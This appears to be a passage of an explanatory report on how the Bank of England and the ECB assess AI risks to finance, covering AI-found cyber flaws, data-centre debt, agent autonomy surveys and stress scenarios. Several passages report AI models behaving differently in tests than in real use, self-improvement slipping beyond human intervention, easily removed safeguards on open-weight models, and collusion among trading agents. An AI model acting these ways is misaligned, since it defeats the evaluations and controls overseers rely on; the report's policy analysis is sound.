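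The tests had no active defenders, so they did not show that AI could reliably break into a well-protected bank. But the FPC warned firms not to assume that this limit would last. It also identified a danger in fixing the flaws that AI uncovers, even if no attack succeeds. Banks and their suppliers have to test each fix and install it on live systems. If they have to do this far more often and in a hurry, they will make more mistakes, some of which will cause outages.

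In July, the Bank of England set out the committee's three scenarios for how this could develop. In the best case, defenders fix flaws as fast as attackers find them, and the main problem is constant strain on staff and systems. In the middle case, large banks defend themselves well, but an attack on a smaller shared supplier or a telecoms company disrupts many of them at once. In the worst case, criminals get hold of powerful models quickly, the backlog of unfixed flaws rises sharply, and disruption spreads through payments, trading and settlement.

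Which of these happens depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The FPC cited evidence that they may be only four to eight months behind the best closed models and that users can often remove their safeguards easily. Restricting access to a model like Mythos therefore probably gives defenders less than a year of extra time. Small firms may struggle to use that time well because they have fewer security staff and depend more on outside software.

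### Borrowing to build data centres

The FPC's 2025 report was mainly about financial firms that use AI. In 2026 the committee also examined how AI companies finance their data centres. That financing could hurt lenders even if every AI model worked perfectly. By then, AI companies made up about half the value of the S&P 500, the main US share index, up from a quarter in 2022. Investors' forecasts of what the five largest builders of data centres would spend in 2028 had risen from under $600bn to over $1 trillion in about six months.

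More and more of that money is borrowed. AI companies made up 1% of one index of risky US corporate debt at the end of 2025, but accounted for 41% of new issuance, excluding refinancing, in the first half of 2026. Lenders often finance a data centre for more than ten years, although it may become outdated much sooner if it cannot support the newest chips. If tenants left, the lenders would be owed money on a building worth much less than they had expected.

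Some of the financing is also circular. A technology company invests in an AI developer, which spends the money on the technology company's products. Both then report growth, but if one does worse than expected, the other quickly loses money. Bank of England staff estimated that UK banks could absorb the economic effects of a 45% fall in US share prices, but in that exercise government bond markets kept working.

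The July analysis also left out AI's effect on the labour market, including the risk that job losses would lead to missed mortgage payments. The Bank plans to study this separately.

At the end of August, Bailey raised both the cyber and the investment worries in a letter to the G20 group of large economies. He wrote as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. An FSB letter can press governments to cooperate but does not bind them. He warned that "risks associated with frontier AI will not respect national borders", according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*. TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability* reported that he also said concentrated and intertwined investments in AI could lead to a fall in markets.

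Through the autumn the FPC grew more worried about several shocks hitting together. Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026), published on 3 November, reported that the committee thought this more likely and had flagged AI, private credit and borrowing by investors. It still kept the capital buffer, which it can release in a crisis, at 2%. On 9 November Bailey credited AI investment with helping Britain's economy hold up, but warned of trouble if profits arrived late or the public lost trust in AI, as EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* reported.

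The FPC made this its official view in the November *Financial Stability Report*. It described AI financing as increasingly complex, circular and opaque, and judged that it was tying the world's financial institutions more closely together. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected the largest technology companies to issue more than $305bn of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all borrowing by investment-grade companies. So far, the FPC has seen only limited spillovers from one market to another, even though investors repeatedly changed their minds about AI companies' future earnings in the second half of the year.

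### How much freedom firms give AI now

The November report was also more direct about AI agents. The Bank of England's FPC wrote that recent incidents had shown how difficult it is to align and control both single agents and groups of interacting agents. It said capabilities had grown most notably since July in agents and open-weight models. It also again described deeper ties between firms, this time through shared technologies and suppliers.

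British financial firms, however, still keep their AI agents under close control. On 26 October, the Bank and the FCA published a survey that 196 firms answered, 105 of them in full. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported the results. A firm can appear in more than one row of the table because it may run several kinds of agent.

| What the agents may do | Share of firms that completed the full survey |
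|---|---|
| Support a decision that a person makes | 80% |
| Act within fixed rules | 46% |
| Act with some independence, but ask a person to approve certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as making trades or payments. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's summary of a Financial Times report. The herding and collusion that Hall described are therefore still mostly a future danger, at least from the most advanced agents.

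Financial firms already depend on outside suppliers for AI. Outside companies provided 53% of the AI systems firms considered most important, up from 35% two years earlier. The three largest suppliers of cloud services and computing power accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported. Only 24% of firms said they understood their outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety.

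The firms reported on themselves, and those that answered may not be typical. Nearly all had an AI policy, but only about half reported monitoring their systems continuously. A firm that does not monitor its agents closely may misjudge how independently they act.

The FPC wants safeguards to grow as firms give AI agents more authority, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Agents that work for customers may cause trouble sooner than trading agents. If savers let their agents move money whenever another bank pays more, a bank could lose deposits in hours instead of the weeks it would once have taken, leaving it little time to raise cash. This could happen even if every agent worked as intended. Some institutions have already restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts. It is also unclear who should compensate a customer when an agent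 makes a bad payment.

### The ECB's emphasis

ECB staff, rather than its Governing Council, published an analysis of these risks a year before the FPC did. In *The rise of artificial intelligence*, an article in the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* of May 2024, Leitner, Singh and colleagues argued that the threat to the system depends on how widely firms adopt AI and how few suppliers they use. They discussed herding and cyber risk, as the FPC later did, but gave more prominence to suppliers that could become too big to fail. By the November 2025 edition, the ECB was also warning that high share prices, concentrated in a few large US technology companies, could fall abruptly and hurt European investment funds.

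The ECB's supervisors focus mainly on what happens inside banks. For 2026 to 2028 they planned to look more closely at how banks use AI, especially generative AI, and manage its risks. Three other European authorities, rather than the ECB, oversee the most critical technology suppliers under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025.

The FPC has paid much more attention than the ECB to how autonomous agents might behave together and to attacks that use frontier models. This is partly because the FPC has a system-wide remit and partly because these ECB documents all predate Mythos.

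## Do they plan for rapid or transformative AI?

Among senior officials at the two central banks, Sarah Breeden has been the most explicit about preparing for rapid progress. At Sintra in June 2026, she said that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling in less and less time, and suggested that AI's advances that spring in finding security flaws might mean an even faster pace. She told the central bankers there that scenario analysis would be essential. The Bank of England has started some of this analysis, but most of it covers cyber attacks and markets, and little of it considers an economy in which AI does most of the work.

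### Breeden's questions at Sintra

Breeden treated AI's capability, computing power, adoption and finance as interdependent, so a planner could build scenarios by combining them. For example, models might keep improving while lenders become unwilling to finance data centres, leaving banks with losses. Breeden did not work through any such scenario.

She did ask what would happen if the next surprise put the latest capabilities in the hands of bad actors, or if models became harder to evaluate and control. On the second question, she pointed to evidence that some models already behave differently in tests than in real use. Neither question covers what would happen to wages or mortgages if AI replaced large numbers of office workers.

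Breeden was more concrete about recovery. When a bank fails financially, deposit insurance protects its customers, and regulators can keep a large bank operating by making its bondholders absorb losses. She asked whether a bank disabled by a cyber attack needs similar backing. One option is a system that lets another institution take over its basic functions, as in Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, launched in 2022. Regulators could also require key firms to keep a completely separate backup, or to be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from blank machines.

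For trading agents, she raised the possibility of a market-wide emergency stop, like the circuit breakers that exchanges use to halt trading after a steep fall. Designers might also build public aims, such as orderly markets, into the agents' goals. She presented all of these as questions to explore, and the Bank has not adopted them as policy.

Breeden had different concerns in October 2024, when she spoke about AI at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority. Slaughter and May's *New winds blowing* highlighted her comments on how firms govern their AI and on whether regulators' powers should reach the companies that build the models. Six months after the speech, the FPC was still writing about economic change "over the coming decades". By June 2026, Breeden thought her list of the most worrying uses of AI could be out of date within a year.

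### Why Bailey puts testing before regulation

Andrew Bailey addressed AI self-improvement in *Frontier AI and the question of governance*, an article published on the Bank's website on 30 September 2026 and described by Ingham (2026) in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*. He claimed that the most advanced models improve themselves through "recursive learning". If people cannot intervene effectively, he wrote, this resembles "a closed loop in which the model progressively governs itself". He argued that society then risks losing its ability to oversee the system, which matters more as the system becomes more capable.

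People at AI companies still decide what to build and when to release it. Bailey worried that once they no longer make those decisions, it may be too late to find out whether people can intervene.

He therefore wanted rigorous tests, before and after a model's release, to make sure that people can intervene and that intervening works. Formal regulation might follow, but he thought it was the wrong place to start. Harding (2026), in *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*, and Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, both emphasised this order. It makes some sense, because a law requiring developers to keep control of their models would achieve little if nobody knew how to check that they had it.

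But the plan relies on tests that Breeden had already questioned. A model that behaves differently when it is being tested might stop when told to in the laboratory but not later. Without regulation, someone has to persuade developers to submit their models and to hold back any that fail. The Bank has little power to do this itself. Even the critical third parties regime would not let regulators decide whether a developer's next model was safe to release.

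### A simulated market of AI investors

The Bank's most direct experiment with AI agents is Project Logos, which it runs with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. According to the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the researchers will build an artificial market of simulated portfolio managers. Some will follow fixed rules, while others will use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to interpret information and decide what to hold. The researchers can then compare the two groups under the same conditions and see when the AI managers start to make similar choices.

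Suppose twenty managers each follow a rule to sell a share if it falls to a set price, and each rule sets a different price. If the share starts to fall, they will sell one after another. Twenty managers that use the same language model might instead interpret bad news the same way and all sell at once. If the selling spread out again when researchers gave the managers different models, that would suggest the shared model was the cause. The BIS also wants the project to examine how such behaviour amplifies stress and which interventions might change it.

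The project is due to produce a proof-of-concept report. On 4 June 2026 the BIS still listed it as ongoing and gave no findings on its project page. The results may date quickly because developers replace their models so often. In May, Bailey thought they replaced a model after three or four months. By July he was telling MPs that it was two or three months, according to the Treasury Committee's *Bank of England Financial Stability Reports* (2026).

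### A stress scenario in which AI disappoints

AI also features in the Bank's current system-wide exploratory scenario, although the exercise is mainly about private markets, where funds lend to companies or buy them outside the public stock and bond markets. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) describes how the 46 participants, including banks, insurers, pension funds and asset managers, estimate their losses in a severe five-year global downturn and explain how they would react. The Bank then tells them how the others responded and lets them revise their answers.

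In the scenario, geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and makes energy and computer hardware scarce. AI becomes more expensive to use, developers produce new models more slowly, and the expected productivity gains arrive late. Software companies also lose value, because investors still expect AI to take some of their business eventually. The table compares an invented scenario of rapid progress with the figures that the Bank of England gave participants.

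| | The Bank's scenario | Rapid AI progress (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| AI development | Slows | Speeds up |
| UK output | Falls by 4% | Rises quickly |
| UK unemployment | Peaks at 7.5% | Rises well above 7.5% |
| UK inflation | Peaks at 7% | Could rise or fall |
| UK technology shares | Fall by 50% | AI suppliers gain, while firms they displace collapse |

The second scenario would instead test how banks cope with job losses while the economy grows. In most recessions output and employment fall together, and lenders base their estimates of losses on that experience. If AI raised output while replacing office workers, mortgage arrears could rise despite strong national growth. A bank that had prepared only for ordinary recessions might not recognise the danger until its customers stopped paying.

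It is still worth testing what happens if AI disappoints. Stephen Blyth, an external member of the FPC, told MPs in July that AI companies' share prices depend on a very optimistic path for their future earnings. Bailey said at the same hearing that the Bank had run a stress exercise in which an AI bubble burst and UK growth fell. The scenario documents and the July testimony contain no equivalent exercise for an AI boom that puts people out of work.

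That could change with the next system-wide exercise. Bank officials were discussing turmoil caused by AI as one option, according to *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal on 21 October. The report relied on unnamed sources, one of whom said the Bank had decided nothing yet. Such turmoil could also mean a stock market crash or a cyber attack, neither of which requires AI to transform the economy.

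### Was the Bank waiting to see?

The Treasury Committee accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach. It demanded that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority run AI-specific stress tests, and that the Treasury bring the major AI and cloud providers under the critical third parties regime by the end of 2026.

Breeden (2026) rejected the charge on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* and listed the Bank's work, including its surveys, its consortium with industry and its discussions with banks and insurers. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had published two scenarios of AI-enabled cyber attacks for firms to use in their own tests. Breeden agreed that stress testing was valuable but did not promise a test devoted to AI. She wrote that the Bank was analysing scenarios for a range of plausible economic and market outcomes from AI, and that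 these would inform its wider stress tests.

This analysis could be the kind of planning that rapid progress calls for, but Breeden's letter did not describe the scenarios, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether they include mass unemployment or very fast growth. Much of the other work she listed was gathering information, and she wrote that the Bank would act "when justified", which is close to what the MPs had criticised.

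Events since then partly support both sides. By July, four companies were due to enter the critical third parties regime, which none had entered by the previous December. The FPC also asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets from the Bank and the FCA, which published another survey in October. Progress on a stress test has been slower. Breeden discussed the value of AI-related stress tests in her 2024 Hong Kong speech, and Jonathan Hall raised it in evidence to the Committee's inquiry. Two years after the speech, the Bank was still considering whether to run a system-wide exercise on AI.

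At the July hearing, the MP Bobby Dean asked Bailey what he had failed to foresee. Bailey answered that the developers had been surprised too, and that he had discussed this with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He said that progress had reached the vertical part of an exponential curve. An exponential curve has no vertical part, because it always takes the same time to double. Breeden's claim that the doubling time is getting shorter is more precise, and more alarming if true. The developers' surprise also weakens Bailey's defence, because if even they cannot forecast their own models, the Bank has more reason to prepare for several possible speeds of progress.

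Dean also asked whether Bailey still believed that technology-neutral rules were good enough for AI. Bailey did not answer directly. He separated cyber risk from banks' own use of AI, and said trading by autonomous agents was still "more talk than actuality". He then raised a legal problem, stressing that he was not a lawyer. A human agent who exceeds instructions can be held liable, but an AI agent is not a legal person, so he thought the bank would probably be responsible for whatever its agent did. Breeden had gone further at Sintra, saying existing frameworks were not designed for autonomous agents and that having a person approve every action was unlikely to be realistic.

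The Bank has at least shifted resources towards AI. When another MP asked about staffing on climate change, Bailey replied that the Bank allocates staff by relative risk, and that AI had risen up the list of risks "very rapidly".

### Looking for a transformative scenario at the ECB

Lane's March speech comes closest to a scenario for transformative AI. It cites research in which AI and robots do most of the work, and it goes beyond a passing mention by describing a sequence of events in which interest rates rise during an investment boom and later fall sharply. But Lane gave no dates or probabilities for this sequence.

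His July speech, Schnabel's speech in March and the 2025 strategy statement do not put figures on such an economy either. The highest of the ECB staff estimates that Vujčić presented in December is an extra 0.4 percentage points of productivity growth a year. The ECB Blog study of hiring looked only a year ahead. None of these documents contains a worked-out scenario of mass job loss or human-level AI, though the ECB may have done such work internally or published it elsewhere.

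It already has a suitable method, the reverse stress test, which works backwards from a bad outcome. If supervisors ran one on AI, each bank would have to identify the borrowers, suppliers and sources of funding that rapid progress might threaten, without anyone needing to agree on when AI will reach a given level.

### Planning now or waiting for evidence

The economist Anton Korinek has argued for planning around several possible speeds of AI progress. In an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine in December 2023, he compared three scenarios. In the first, AI keeps changing the economy much as past technologies did. In the other two, it learns to do all human work, either within twenty years or within five. Output grows quickly in both of these, but wages eventually collapse because machines can do whatever people do. Without choosing between the scenarios, a central bank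 can use them to look for places where its models, or its banks, would fail.

Rapid AI progress also need not be likely to justify planning for it. Even if the AI Futures Project's forecast for automating white-collar work were ten times too high, there would still be a 3.5–6.5% chance of such AI before 2028. Firms might then take years to adopt it, which lowers the chance of a sudden economic shock. But the Bank has already asked 46 firms to work through its current stress scenario, which it describes as a "tail risk".

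Another reason to begin is that these exercises take time. The Bank launched the private markets exercise in December 2025 and will publish the final report in 2027. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will grow at least eightfold between the launch and the report. An exercise that begins only after job losses appear in the data may finish too late to help anyone prepare.

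There are serious arguments for waiting. Bank staff check the severity of a stress scenario against past crises and earlier tests, but no past crisis resembles the automation of most office work. They would have to invent the numbers, and firms might treat the results as more reliable than they are. If the Bank published figures for mass unemployment, the public might also mistake them for a forecast and cut their spending, in which case the exercise itself would do some harm. The Bank could limit that risk by starting with a private exercise or a scenario without numbers.

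Electricity took a long time to pay off, which is another reason for patience, although Bailey conceded to MPs in July that AI "may be a lot quicker". Banks and supervisors are also already fixing the security flaws that frontier models uncover, which are an immediate danger. An elaborate exercise about the labour market could take skilled staff away from that work.

Central banks cannot retrain workers, tax AI companies or decide how to share the gains from automation. Elected governments have to do those things, and a central bank that appeared to recommend them would risk its independence. Central banks therefore have good reason to leave the remedies to others, but they should still study the losses. If unemployed office workers stop paying their mortgages, the damage to banks falls within the Bank of England's stability objective and the ECB's supervisory duties, whatever caused it.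 The G7's leaders seem to agree that the subject belongs partly to central banks. Breeden noted that in June 2026 they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's risks and opportunities, including its effects on labour markets.
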